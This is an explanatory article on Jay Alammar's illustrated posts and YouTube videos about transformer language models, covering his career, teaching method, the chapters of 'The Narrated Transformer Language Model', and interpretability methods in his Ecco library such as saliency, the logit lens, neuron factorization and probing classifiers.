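# Jay Alammar's video explanations of language models, including "The Narrated Transformer Language Model"

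## Alammar, his illustrated posts and his videos

Jay Alammar is a software engineer and machine learning educator who explains language models mainly through diagrams. His best-known work is *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018), a blog post on the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies most current language models. In 2020 he began making YouTube videos in the same style. The longest, "The Narrated Transformer Language Model", runs 29 minutes 30 seconds and also explains the transformer.

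Alammar already had a computer science degree and years of experience in software and start-ups when Google released its machine learning library TensorFlow as open source in 2015, which prompted him to start studying machine learning. His blog grew out of his study notes and led to work for the online school Udacity, where he made lessons on deep learning and language processing. The Org's *Jay Alammar*, an outline of his career, lists him as a partner at the venture capital firm STV from 2018 to 2020. QCon London's *Speaker* page from those years describes him as "VC and Machine Learning Explainer". In 2021 he joined Cohere, which sells access to large language models, and he has been its Director and Engineering Fellow since 2022. AbeBooks' *Jay Alammar*, an undated author page, gives the same title.

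Besides the blog and the channel, Alammar has created Ecco, an open-source Python library for displaying the internal workings of language models. He also has a series of books with Maarten Grootendorst, a developer of text-analysis software, which began with *Hands-On Large Language Models* (2024). Grootendorst says in *Books* that this volume has almost 300 custom illustrations, and he lists two successors, a guide to AI agents and a book for Chinese readers on the DeepSeek models.

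### The basic ideas

A machine learning model turns input numbers into an output by means of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Alammar's first video shows a model with exactly one parameter, and in *How GPT3 Works* (2020) he recommends it as a start on GPT-3, the OpenAI model of that year, which has 175 billion. A one-parameter model can be as plain as this:

bill = w × guests

Suppose a model predicts a café bill by multiplying the number of guests by a weight, w. If three guests paid 30 euros and w starts at 4, the model predicts 12, which is 18 too low. Training raises w a little and moves on to the next example, and after enough examples w settles near 10. GPT-3 learned through the same loop of predicting, measuring the error and adjusting, repeated millions of times.

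A neuron does this with many inputs at once. It multiplies each input by a parameter of its own (a weight), adds up the results, adds one more parameter (a bias) and puts the total through a fixed function f, which might replace negative totals with zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. Their outputs form a list of numbers, or vector, which the next layer takes as its input. A neural network is a series of such layers. Without the function f, any number of layers would amount to a single multiplication.

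People who work on transformers also use "layer" to mean a transformer block, a larger unit that contains many neurons. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, and Alammar puts each at 1.8 billion parameters. Together the blocks have about 173 billion parameters, which is nearly all of the model's total.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. In *The Illustrated GPT-2 (Visualizing Transformer Language Models)*, Alammar compares GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to the next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard. His own keyboard app took up 78 megabytes, while the smallest GPT-2 took up about 500 megabytes and the largest perhaps 6.5 gigabytes. The training examples need no human labelling because a window slides along existing text, and at each position the model predicts the next word.

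The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It writes a passage by producing one token, adding it to the input and running again. The input can be at most 1,024 tokens long for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3.

The 2017 transformer was a translation model with two stacks of blocks: an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation using the encoder's output. Later researchers kept one stack or the other. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, the paper Alammar credits with the decoder-only design, dropped the encoder and the part of each decoder block that used its output, leaving a stack of six blocks that could only continue a text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also use the decoder-only design. BERT, a 2018 Google model, uses encoder blocks instead, so it can take in the words on both sides of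 a given word but does not write one token after another.

Alammar's most famous post is a slightly awkward guide to current systems because it explains the encoder-decoder architecture. A course page at Illinois Wesleyan University recommends the post for its details of a language model's inner workings, but refers students to other sources for an accurate overall picture.

### What is on the channel

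Alammar's channel has 42 videos, ten of which last a minute or less. The table lists the longer ones about language models, image generation or his way of working.

| Kind | Video | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First introductions | Jay's Visual Intro to AI | 9:30 |
| | Making Money from AI by Predicting Sales | 21:15 |
| | How GPT3 Works | 13:42 |
| | Language Processing with BERT: The 3 Minute Intro | 6:10 |
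| Companions to posts | The Illustrated Retrieval Transformer | 7:14 |
| | The Illustrated Word2vec | 8:44 |
| | Nemesis 2 Intro Remade with AI Generated Images | 3:24 |
| | AI Art Explained | 28:47 |
| Tokenizers | ChatGPT has Never Seen a SINGLE Word | 15:12 |
| | What makes LLM tokenizers different from each other? | 14:13 |
| Looking inside models | Explainable AI Cheat Sheet | 14:09 |
| | Neural Activations & Dataset Examples | 13:13 |
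| | Probing Classifiers | 11:26 |
| | Inspecting Neural Networks with CCA | 19:28 |
| Visual method | My Visualization Tools | 14:00 |
| | The Unreasonable Effectiveness of RNNs | 29:20 |
| | Up and Down the Ladder of Abstraction | 21:00 |

Alammar started with introductory videos. In *YouTube Series*, he announced "Jay's Visual Intro to AI" as a video to give the general public a view of machine learning without hype. It introduces the subject gradually. Prediction, the "simple trick" behind most applications, comes at 4:02 in the nine-and-a-half-minute video, after chapters on why to learn about AI, what it is and how it relates to business.

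"How GPT3 Works" requires more background knowledge. Alammar had published the post of the same name by the end of July 2020, when the programmer Simon Willison recommended it for its custom animations. In the post, Alammar follows the word "robotics" as the model converts it to a vector, passes the vector through its 96 blocks and converts the result back into a word. The BERT introduction followed in 2021 and lasts six minutes, twice the length given in its title.

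The companion videos differ a good deal in how they relate to the posts. In *Remaking Old Computer Graphics With AI Image Generation*, Alammar describes how he used Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney to redraw the opening of Nemesis 2, a 1987 video game. The post compares the three tools and shows most of the new panels beside the old ones. It omits the final picture of the villain, Dr. Venom, because he wanted viewers to see it in sequence and with the music. The video shows the panels that way and includes the ending.

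Alammar gave a talk on word2vec before he published his post about it. Word2vec is a method from 2013 for producing embeddings, the vectors that represent words. It trains a small network to predict which words occur near one another, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Alammar explained this at the QCon London conference in 2019, in a recorded talk that took him about 100 hours and 200 slides to prepare. He then showed how companies such as Airbnb and Alibaba use the method for recommendations, treating the sequence of items a customer views like a sentence, and finished with the effects of recommendation systems at YouTube and Facebook. "The Illustrated Word2vec" reuses the material on embeddings but leaves out how the recommenders work, so its readers miss much of the reason Alammar thought the method mattered outside language. A video with the same title,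 under nine minutes long, appeared on his channel a few years later.

*The Illustrated Retrieval Transformer* has its seven-minute video at the top of the page, ahead of the text. The subject is RETRO, a DeepMind model that looks things up. For each chunk of the prompt after the first, the system

1. runs the text through BERT and averages the resulting vectors into one,
2. searches a database of 2 trillion tokens for the two passages whose vectors lie closest,
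3. supplies those passages, along with the text that followed each of them in its original document, to the language model.

RETRO brings back the encoder, using it to process the retrieved passages and a decoder to continue the prompt. Alammar argues that a model needs its parameters for knowledge of language, while dates and names can be stored more efficiently in a database. He writes that RETRO performed on a par with GPT-3 at about 4% of its size, though he gives GPT-3's size as 185 billion parameters in this post and correctly as 175 billion in the earlier one.

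"AI Art Explained" is four times as long as the RETRO video and covers the same material as "The Illustrated Stable Diffusion", a post Alammar revised in November 2022. Image generators like Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. A language model turns the user's description into vectors that guide each step, and Alammar has said this overlap with language models is one of the things that drew him to the subject.

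The two tokenizer videos came out after the release of ChatGPT. They explain a step that Alammar's GPT-3 post left out by asking readers to assume "for now" that a token is a word. Before the model does anything, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an identification number, so in that sense ChatGPT has never seen a word. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units of text, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. The splits depend on the tokenizer's training text and vocabulary size, so models differ in how they divide the same sentence. The longer title of the 14-minute video lists GPT-4, Flan-T5, StarCoder and BERT as examples.

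The four videos on looking inside models total a little under an hour. Alammar posted them between the Narrated Transformer and the BERT introduction, so in 2020 or 2021, around the time of his work on Ecco. After he joined Cohere, the channel shifted toward using models, with clips on the application-building tools LangChain and LlamaIndex, then a video on agents. This fits what he said in February 2023 on the Practical AI podcast episode *Applied NLP solutions & AI education*, that the vast majority of his work by then started from models other people had trained. His latest uploads include a short announcement of his 2025 course with DeepLearning.AI.

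### How he makes an explanation

The reasons Alammar gives for explaining things mostly concern his own learning. On Practical AI he estimated that he understands perhaps 20% of a new paper from reading it. To explain it in public he has to understand much more, because he does not want to publish something wrong under his name. He also wanted something to show for every few months of study, and a tutorial gave him that. He advises others to pick a medium and start, without waiting to make a masterpiece.

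Alammar's drawing style took longer to develop. His early pieces included interactive web pages on the mathematics of learning, which were slow to build. In Data Science Dojo's interview *RAG, AI Education & Transformation Within Industry*, recorded around the end of 2024, he traces the change to his time at Udacity and to a lunch with Luis Serrano, another teacher there, who showed him how he put a lesson together. Around then Alammar started using Keynote, Apple's presentation software. His 14-minute video "My Visualization Tools" explains that setup, including the colours he reuses.

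Alammar made the change to work faster. He told Data Science Dojo that he cannot see what is wrong with a figure until it is on the screen, and that nearly everything on his blog is the sixth or seventh version. The figures in *Hands-On Large Language Models* took closer to ten versions. He compared the process to a diffusion model, where each pass makes the picture a little clearer and no one can skip to the last pass.

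Over the years, Alammar has built up a stock of symbols, some of them adapted from research papers. Vectors, matrices and layers each have a consistent look, so a new model needs new drawings only for its new parts. He said that one purpose of the GPT-2 post was to add more pictures of self-attention, the part of a block that brings in information from other tokens, so that later models would be easier to describe.

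Alammar's other fixed habit is to explain the intuition before the mathematics or code, because he found papers intimidating when they did the reverse. "The Illustrated Transformer" first presents the model as a single closed box that takes in a sentence and outputs its translation, then shows what is inside. In the GPT-3 post, he outlines training and prediction, then goes through the same steps again in more detail.

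Alammar has commented on "Up and Down the Ladder of Abstraction", an interactive essay that the interface designer Bret Victor published in 2011. Victor works out how a toy car should steer along a road. He starts with one car at one moment, then draws its whole path, then the paths for every setting of the steering rule, and returns to a single case whenever he sees something strange in the overview. Alammar also moves between levels in his posts, but mostly from the whole down to the parts, and he uses fixed pictures where Victor gives the reader controls.

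The other commentary concerns Andrej Karpathy's "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of RNNs", from 2015, which Alammar credits in both interviews with helping him understand text generation. RNNs, or recurrent neural networks, process a text one step at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. They were the standard design for language before the transformer, which, as 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* explains, takes in a whole passage in parallel. Karpathy trained small RNNs to produce imitation Shakespeare and computer code character by character. He also coloured the text according to the output of single neurons, and found one that switched on inside quotation marks. Alammar uses similar pictures in his own work on neuron activations. He also names Chris Olah, known for illustrated essays on neural networks, and Andrew Trask, who taught the subject with a network in 13 lines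 of Python, as models for his own work.

In a 2021 paper for the workshop Rethinking ML Papers, Alammar described all this as a workflow that runs from drawings and animations through interactive figures and notebooks to working software. He reported that the resulting articles had drawn over three million reads, which shows their reach but is little evidence of how much readers understood. A method that puts intuition first also has to leave things out, and Alammar is open about this. In the 2018 post he sets out to "oversimplify things a bit", and he closes the first part of the GPT-2 post with a list of his shortcuts. He had treated words and tokens as the same thing, shown the model in use but not in training, turned vectors on their side to fit the page, and mostly passed over layer normalization, which rescales the vectors between steps and which he calls "pretty important".

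## How "The Narrated Transformer" explains a language model

"The Narrated Transformer Language Model" explains how a transformer continues a text, from input words to output probabilities. In the video's description, Alammar says it is for people with various levels of machine learning experience and links to a code notebook for a simple transformer language model. He also placed the video near the top of "The Illustrated Transformer" in 2020, calling it "a gentler approach to the topic".

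The video takes quite a different approach from that post, as shown by the chapter list on its page in the course directory Class Central, *The Narrated Transformer Language Model*. WestGrid's 2023 course page, *Video The Transformer*, nevertheless describes the video as Alammar going over the post.

| Chapter of the video | Starts | Lasts | The subject in the 2018 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intro | 0:00 | 4:18 | Opens with a translation system |
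| The Architecture of the Transformer | 4:18 | 2:53 | Encoder and decoder stacks |
| Model Training | 7:11 | 2:50 | Near the end |
| Component 1: FFNN | 10:01 | 2:26 | A few sentences |
| Component 2: Self-Attention | 12:27 | 2:32 | The longest part |
| Tokenization | 14:59 | 4:43 | Absent |
| Embedding | 19:42 | 4:29 | Short, before self-attention |
| Projecting the Output | 24:11 | 1:40 | After the decoder |
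| Visualizing Probabilities | 25:51 | 3:39 | Pictures in the part on training |

Alammar spends more than nine minutes, nearly a third of the video, on tokenization and embedding, and five minutes in total on the two components of the transformer block. He explains those components before returning to the input, although a text has to become tokens and then embeddings before any block can process it.

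### Architecture and training

Each token has a vector that travels up through the stack of blocks along its own path. Because the vectors stay the same length throughout (512 numbers in the original transformer and 768 in the smallest GPT-2), designers can stack as many blocks as their computing resources allow. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* describes what happens inside a block as "mixing" between paths, done by self-attention, and "mapping" along each path separately, done by the feed-forward network. When the last token's vector leaves the top block, the model converts it into a prediction.

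Starting from a language model makes training easier to explain because the model needs only text, while the translation system in the post needs pairs of sentences, such as "je suis étudiant" and "i am a student". Given "robot must obey orders", a language model predicts "must", "obey" and "orders" in a single pass, because it processes all the positions in parallel and masks the later words at each one.

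Then the model has to measure its error. The post contains a loose statement here: to compare the predicted probabilities with the correct answer, "we simply subtract one from the other." Alammar points readers to cross-entropy for the details, and cross-entropy is what language models actually use. It takes the probability p that the model gave to the correct token and computes

loss = −ln p

Alammar's toy vocabulary has six entries, including "thanks". Suppose an untrained model gives each a probability of 1/6 when the right answer is "thanks". The loss is 1.79, and it would fall to 0.11 if the model gave "thanks" 90%. Alammar's shortcut of subtracting the probabilities doesn't give this loss, but it does give the correction, because the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score equals the predicted probability minus the target. The slope is 0.17 − 1 = −0.83 for "thanks" and 0.17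 − 0 = 0.17 for each of the others, so training raises the score for "thanks" and lowers the other five.

### The feed-forward network

A feed-forward network takes in the vector at one position and returns a vector of the same length. In the usual design, described in Calvin University's programming exercise *Implementing self-attention*, the network widens the vector to about four times its length, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original length.

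FFN(x) = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

In the smallest GPT-2, the vector goes from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back. W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and all four are the same at every position in the text.

In his 2025 course, Alammar uses the prompt "the Shawshank" as an example. In text from the web, "Shawshank" is most often followed by "Redemption", because of the film. A network that received only the vector for "Shawshank" could still learn to predict "Redemption". The example is slightly simplified, since a tokenizer may well split a rare name into pieces, and the network alone would then have only the last piece to predict from.

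Students who do the Calvin University exercise build this kind of model, which can use only one token at a time, before they add attention. It is a language model, but a poor one, since it gives the same probabilities after "the" whatever the passage is about. I think the main advantage of the video's order is that a beginner has a complete predictor after one component, with an obvious defect for the next component to repair.

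The post follows the order of computation inside a block and starts with the new idea of 2017, which suits readers who already know older translation systems. Other readers encounter queries, keys and values before they have seen what the rest of the model can do without them.

How accurate is it to call the feed-forward network a store of next-word statistics? Alammar himself calls this a high-level intuition and a reasonable first approach, and adds that these networks do more complicated things. Rose-Hulman (2025), in slides for a university course, describes the layers as performing key-value look-up. The description comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), by Mor Geva and colleagues. Leaving out the biases, the formula above can be written one neuron at a time:

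FFN(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + f(k₃·x) v₃ + …

The dot in k₁·x stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Each key k is a row of W₁, and its dot product with x measures how well the input matches some pattern. Each value v is a column of W₂, and the neuron adds it to the output in proportion to the match.

This is only algebra, and it holds for any network of this shape, even an untrained one. The evidence that the network acts as a memory comes from Geva and colleagues, who looked at which texts activated the keys. The keys matched patterns that people could recognise, mostly surface patterns in the lower layers and patterns of meaning in the upper ones. The values tended to favour tokens likely to come straight after the pattern, particularly in the upper layers. So "next-word statistics" is a fair description of the upper layers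 but fits the lower ones less well. In any layer, the output also combines many of these memories, and later layers refine it.

The Shawshank example also understates how much information the feed-forward network receives. In a real block, self-attention comes first, so the network's input vector already contains information from earlier tokens, and a key can match a phrase or a topic as well as a single word.

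The feed-forward network has plenty of room for storage. With a hidden layer four times as wide as its input, it holds two-thirds of a block's weights, or about 1.2 billion in each block of GPT-3.

### Self-attention

Alammar's example for self-attention, again from the 2025 course, is "the dog chased the llama because it". A sensible continuation depends on which animal "it" refers to, and the embedding of "it" doesn't identify the animal. Self-attention scores the relevance of each token so far, then adds information from the relevant ones to the vector for "it". If "llama" scores highest, that vector will include some of the representation of the llama.

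The prompt doesn't make clear which animal is meant, and Alammar asks viewers to assume that earlier text has pointed to the llama. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a similar fragment, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", to illustrate this uncertainty. The next words might be "was too tired" or "was too wide", so at this stage a good vector for "it" might include something of both the chicken and the road.

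The 2018 post uses a complete sentence, "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". An encoder processes the whole sentence together, and Alammar's picture shows "it" drawing on both "the animal" and the later word "tired". GPT-2 has no access to "tired" when processing "it", and it does not revise "it" afterwards. It has to make the connection in the path for "tired", which can draw on the earlier words. The llama example therefore applies more directly to current chatbots than the post's example does.

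The video spends two and a half minutes on this idea, which is enough to explain it but leaves little time for the arithmetic. It has no chapter on matrices or multiple heads, so viewers who want those will probably need the post. Three trained matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. In *The Illustrated GPT-2 (Visualizing Transformer Language Models)*, Alammar compares the process to searching a filing cabinet. The query is a sticky note with the topic on it, the keys are the labels on the folders, and the values are the contents. The result blends the contents of several folders.

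The post works through the calculation for the word "Thinking" in the two-word input "Thinking Machines":

1. The dot product of the query for "Thinking" with each key gives a score of 112 for "Thinking" and 96 for "Machines".
2. Dividing by 8, the square root of the key's length of 64, gives 14 and 12.
3. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total. For "Thinking" this is e¹⁴ / (e¹⁴ + e¹²) = 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for "Machines".
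4. The output is 0.88 times the value of "Thinking" plus 0.12 times the value of "Machines".

Without the division by 8, softmax would give "Thinking" a weight of 0.9999999. Small changes to the parameters would then have almost no effect on the result, which would provide very little information about how to adjust them during training.

Software does this for all tokens at once by stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V. LUMS (2026), in slides for a university workshop, gives the formula under the heading "Self-attention in one line":

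Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key, and QKᵀ is a table with a score for every pair of tokens. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores, which is the main reason long inputs take so much computation.

The original transformer runs this calculation eight times in parallel in each self-attention layer. Each run, or head, has its own matrices and produces 64 numbers per token. The model joins the eight results into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by one more matrix. One head can link "it" to "the animal" while another links "it" to "tired".

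Alammar writes that the word at the current position will "clearly" have the highest softmax score. The formula doesn't require this, and his own GPT-2 example contradicts it. When the model processes the word "it", 50% of the attention goes to "robot", 30% to "a" and 19% to "it".

When explaining masking, the step that hides later tokens, Alammar first says the model scores those tokens as 0. He then shows the actual method, which sets their scores to minus infinity or a huge negative number before softmax. A raw score of 0 would not hide a token, because e⁰ is 1 and the token would still receive some weight.

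The block adds each component's output to the vector that component received. This is called a residual connection, and LUMS labels the running total the residual stream. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers from each of them and divides the results by the numbers' standard deviation. Rose-Hulman gives the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, which becomes −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34. The 2018 post puts this step after each component, while the LUMS diagram of a decoder-only model puts it before each component and once more before the output.

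### From text to vectors

Tokenization is the video's longest chapter, but the post doesn't cover it. In the post, each word becomes a vector, and the output vocabulary is 10,000 English words. That is enough to follow the rest of the post, but it doesn't explain some behaviour that users notice. LUMS gives the example of asking how many r's are in "strawberry". The model never receives the letters, so it can count the r's only if it has learned how the tokens are spelled.

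The embedding step looks up each token in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, this table has roughly 38 million parameters. Such tables make up a large share of the parameters in small models. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a workshop on building a language model, notes that the larger of two such tables would alone be larger than the workshop's whole model. In GPT-3, the table holds less than half a percent of the parameters.

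A token has the same row wherever it occurs. "Bank" enters the model with the same numbers in a text about rivers as in a text about loans, and the numbers begin to differ only at self-attention.

The attention formula gives the same blend for the same earlier tokens in any order, so the transformer adds a position vector to each embedding to represent word order. None of the video's chapter titles mentions positions. The post covers them, but it makes another imprecise statement, that the vectors follow a pattern "that the model learns". In the 2017 design, sine and cosine functions fix the pattern in advance, as Alammar's own figures and code show. The statement would be true of GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions.

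### From vectors to probabilities

At the top of the stack, the model has to turn its final vector back into words. The post describes a separate layer that produces a raw score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary. GPT-2 instead reuses its embedding table. It computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final vector and that token's row in the table, so a closer match gives a higher score.

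Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, just as it turns scores into weights in self-attention. Suppose that after "the Shawshank" only three tokens have logits worth considering: 9 for "Redemption", 7 for "prison" and 6 for "State". Their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Only the differences between logits matter, so 109, 107 and 106 would give the same probabilities.

The program must still choose a token using the probabilities. It can always take the most probable one, but this can lead to repetitive loops. It can also draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or draw only from the top 40 tokens. The post also mentions beam search, which keeps two or more unfinished translations going and drops the ones that turn out worse. Alammar spends more than twice as long on the display of probabilities as on the projection that produces them, and he later extended such displays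 to predictions from the middle of the stack.

### What has changed since 2020

Most of this account still applies. According to AI Engineer, many newer systems keep the same components and change details such as how efficiently they compute attention and how they handle long inputs, though hybrid designs differ more.

One of these changes reduces memory use. While generating text, a model saves the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and for long texts these take up a lot of space. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, has 32 attention heads per block but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by four heads, which cuts the saved data to a quarter. Some models also restrict certain layers to recent tokens.

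Llama also encodes position by rotating the queries and keys, instead of adding a vector to the embedding. The angle depends on the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key reflects how far apart their tokens are. The feed-forward part has also changed in mixture-of-experts models, where a block contains several feed-forward networks and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model store more without using all its parameters every time.

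A larger omission is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Learning to predict the next token produces a model that continues text. To become an assistant such as ChatGPT, which came out two years after the video, the model needs further training on instructions and on people's judgements of its answers.

Alammar covers rotary position embeddings and shared keys and values in the book chapter that updates his 2018 post. In the post itself, he replaced the 2020 note about the video with a link to his 2025 course.

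## The videos on looking inside a trained model

The transformer's design fixes which calculations a language model performs, but the model learns what to do with them during training. Alammar built the Python library Ecco to examine what a model has learned. In the paper *Ecco*, Alammar (2021) says he built it because our understanding of why transformers succeed lags behind our ability to scale them up. He wanted to help people debug models, explain their behaviour and build intuitions about them.

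Ecco wraps a trained model and records its hidden states and neuron activations while it runs. It displays them as interactive graphics in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. In the example on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a user loads a small GPT-2 model, has it add 20 tokens to a list of European Union countries, and opens each display with a line or two of code.

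The paper links to a demonstration video that is not in the channel's list of uploads. The other four videos are on the list, and their titles describe general methods.

| Video | Written companion | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ecco demonstration | The whole 2021 paper | What can a user see in a running model? |
| Explainable AI Cheat Sheet | The cheat sheet of the same name | What kinds of explanation are there? |
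| Neural Activations & Dataset Examples | The paper's section on neurons, and the 2020 post "Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models" | What makes neurons respond? |
| Probing Classifiers | The paper's study of BERT | Can a simple model read a property from the vectors? |
| Inspecting Neural Networks with CCA | The paper's section on hidden states | How similar are two sets of vectors? |

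The cheat sheet video is the broadest, covering five categories of methods for explaining machine learning models in general. It came out by 21 June 2021, when Kim (2021) reposted its description on his blog in *Explainable AI Cheat Sheet*. The categories help a viewer choose a method, but they don't show whether a particular explanation is right.

The channel has no separate video on two of Ecco's main displays, input saliency and rankings across layers. Viewers can read about them in the paper, the 2020 post or its 2021 sequel, "Finding the Words to Say".

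### Input saliency

An image classifier that labels a photograph "husky" may be responding to the dog or to the snow behind it. Input saliency gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Researchers had mostly used it on models that sort texts into categories. Ecco calculates it for every token that a language model writes, with a method known as gradient times input:

saliency of token i = ‖∇ᵢf × Xᵢ‖₂

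Xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and f is the model's score for the token it generated. The gradient ∇ᵢf lists how quickly f would change with each number in the embedding. Ecco multiplies the gradient and the embedding entry by entry, then squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root. It divides each token's result by the total for all input tokens to get a percentage.

Alammar tested GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on the year of William Shakespeare's birth. It correctly produced 1564, as the two tokens "15" and "64". For "15", the name received 53% of the importance, "year" 22% and "born" 14%. This pattern makes sense because the name identifies the person and the other two words identify the kind of fact.

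The percentages don't show where the model stores the date or how it combines "born" with the name. They also don't show whether a token raised or lowered the score for the output. Suppose a token's embedding is (4, 1) and its gradient is (0.5, −2). The products are 2 and −2, which add up to 0, so to a first approximation the token doesn't change the score. The formula still gives it a saliency of 2.8. A token that counted against "15" could also look important.

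A gradient also describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, while deleting or replacing a word is a large change. A better way to find out whether GPT2-XL needed the word "born" is to remove it and run the model again. Alammar chose the formula because Atanasova and colleagues found in 2020 that it performed well on text classification, but that result only indirectly supports using it on generated text.

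### Rankings after each layer

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist showed in 2020 that one can apply a transformer's last step, from vector to vocabulary scores, to the hidden states from earlier layers as well. This method is now known as the logit lens. Alammar credits nostalgebraist's "compelling visual treatments" and built similar plots into Ecco. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the calculation as

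logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state after some layer, norm is the model's last normalization step, and W is the matrix that produces the logits. Sorting the vocabulary by the result ranks every token, with 1 for the most probable. Repeating this after each layer shows where the token that the model eventually output reached rank 1.

Ecco can also show how a model ranks two candidate tokens after each layer. Alammar gave "The keys to the cabinet" to DistilGPT-2, a compressed GPT-2 with six layers, and compared the rankings of "is" and "are" as the next word. The subject is "keys", so only "are" is grammatical, but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The model ranked "is" higher after each of the first five layers and "are" higher only after the last. Alammar asks why the first five layers fail but does not answer the question.

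Perhaps the last layer matches the verb to its subject, or earlier layers may already represent the plural in a form that W can't convert properly. The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode words in the same way as the final one, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports several problems with that assumption. The readouts favour some tokens and are unreliable in early layers, and the method fails entirely for some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A bias toward "is" would produce the same readout as a real failure of grammar.

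A researcher could run the model on "The key to the cabinet", copy the hidden state for "cabinet" after layer five, and paste it into the same position in a run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model then wrote "is" instead of "are", the copied hidden state must already have carried information about whether "key" was singular or plural.

Alammar recommends this kind of next step, though not this particular test. He agrees with the researchers Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos that visualization helps build intuitions, and that researchers should use it as a starting point for hypotheses they can test and might have to give up.

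The method has led to some interesting findings despite its faults. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists several from logit lenses and related methods, including that models refine their predictions gradually from layer to layer and that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce a word in another language.

### Neuron activations

A neuron activation is the number that one unit of a feed-forward network outputs for a given token. The "dataset examples" in Alammar's title are passages from a large collection of text that strongly activate a neuron. People often read them to guess what the neuron detects, and Geva and colleagues studied feed-forward keys in much the same way. The strongest examples can mislead, though, because a neuron may also respond more weakly to something unrelated.

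There are also a lot of neurons to read about. DistilGPT-2 has 3,072 in each of its six layers, or 18,432 in total. Ecco therefore looks for groups of neurons that respond together, using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). It starts from a table A with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

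A ≈ W × H

This W is unrelated to the matrix in the logit lens. It records how strongly each neuron belongs to each group, or factor, and H records how active each factor is at each token. Suppose three neurons respond to a short count like this:

| | 1 | , | 2 | , |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors reproduce the table exactly. The first is active at the numbers and contains neuron A with a weight of 2 and neuron C with a weight of 1. The second is active at the commas and contains neuron B with a weight of 3 and neuron C with a weight of 1.

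In the 2020 post's counting example, which uses real activations, one factor contains 5,449 of the 18,432 neurons, the other contains 8,542, and they share 4,365. So 80% of the neurons in the smaller factor also belong to the larger one, and nearly half of all the neurons belong to neither. The factors are overlapping patterns of activity rather than separate parts of the network.

In the paper, Alammar breaks the first layer's response to a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* into ten factors. One factor seems to follow pronouns. Others are active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which he takes as a sign that some neurons are sensitive to position.

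The user chooses the number of factors and names them, and a different number may split a pattern or merge two. A factor that is active on the pronouns of one passage might be responding to the subjects of sentences, so the user needs to check it on other texts. Even a well-named factor doesn't show that the neurons in it affect what the model writes. Someone has to switch those neurons off or turn them up to test that.

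### Probing classifiers

A probing classifier is a small model trained to read a property, such as part of speech, from another model's internal vectors. In the Ecco paper, Alammar examines whether BERT's feed-forward networks contain information about parts of speech. Many researchers had probed BERT's hidden states, but he knew of no one who had probed its feed-forward activations for information about tokens.

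He ran 10,000 English tokens through BERT and recorded the hidden state and the 3,072 feed-forward activations at each of the 12 layers. He then trained linear classifiers on 67% of the tokens, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of five trials.

A probe can score well by memorizing that "cabinet" is a noun, without finding anything grammatical in the vectors. To check for this, Alammar used a method from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, training further probes on control labels that give each word a random part of speech. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels. With BERT's raw embeddings, accuracy was 87.6% but selectivity was only 6.1, because the probe also got 81.5% of the random labels right.

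The results for layers 1 to 4 are the surprising ones. The table includes the control accuracy, which can be calculated from the two figures Alammar reports.

| Layer | Vectors | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward | 93.3 | 78.5 | 14.8 |
| | Hidden state | 93.6 | 75.7 | 17.9 |
| 2 | Feed-forward | 87.3 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| | Hidden state | 94.2 | 73.3 | 20.9 |
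| 3 | Feed-forward | 84.7 | 50.1 | 34.6 |
| | Hidden state | 94.7 | 70.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | Feed-forward | 94.2 | 75.3 | 18.9 |
| | Hidden state | 94.9 | 67.4 | 27.5 |

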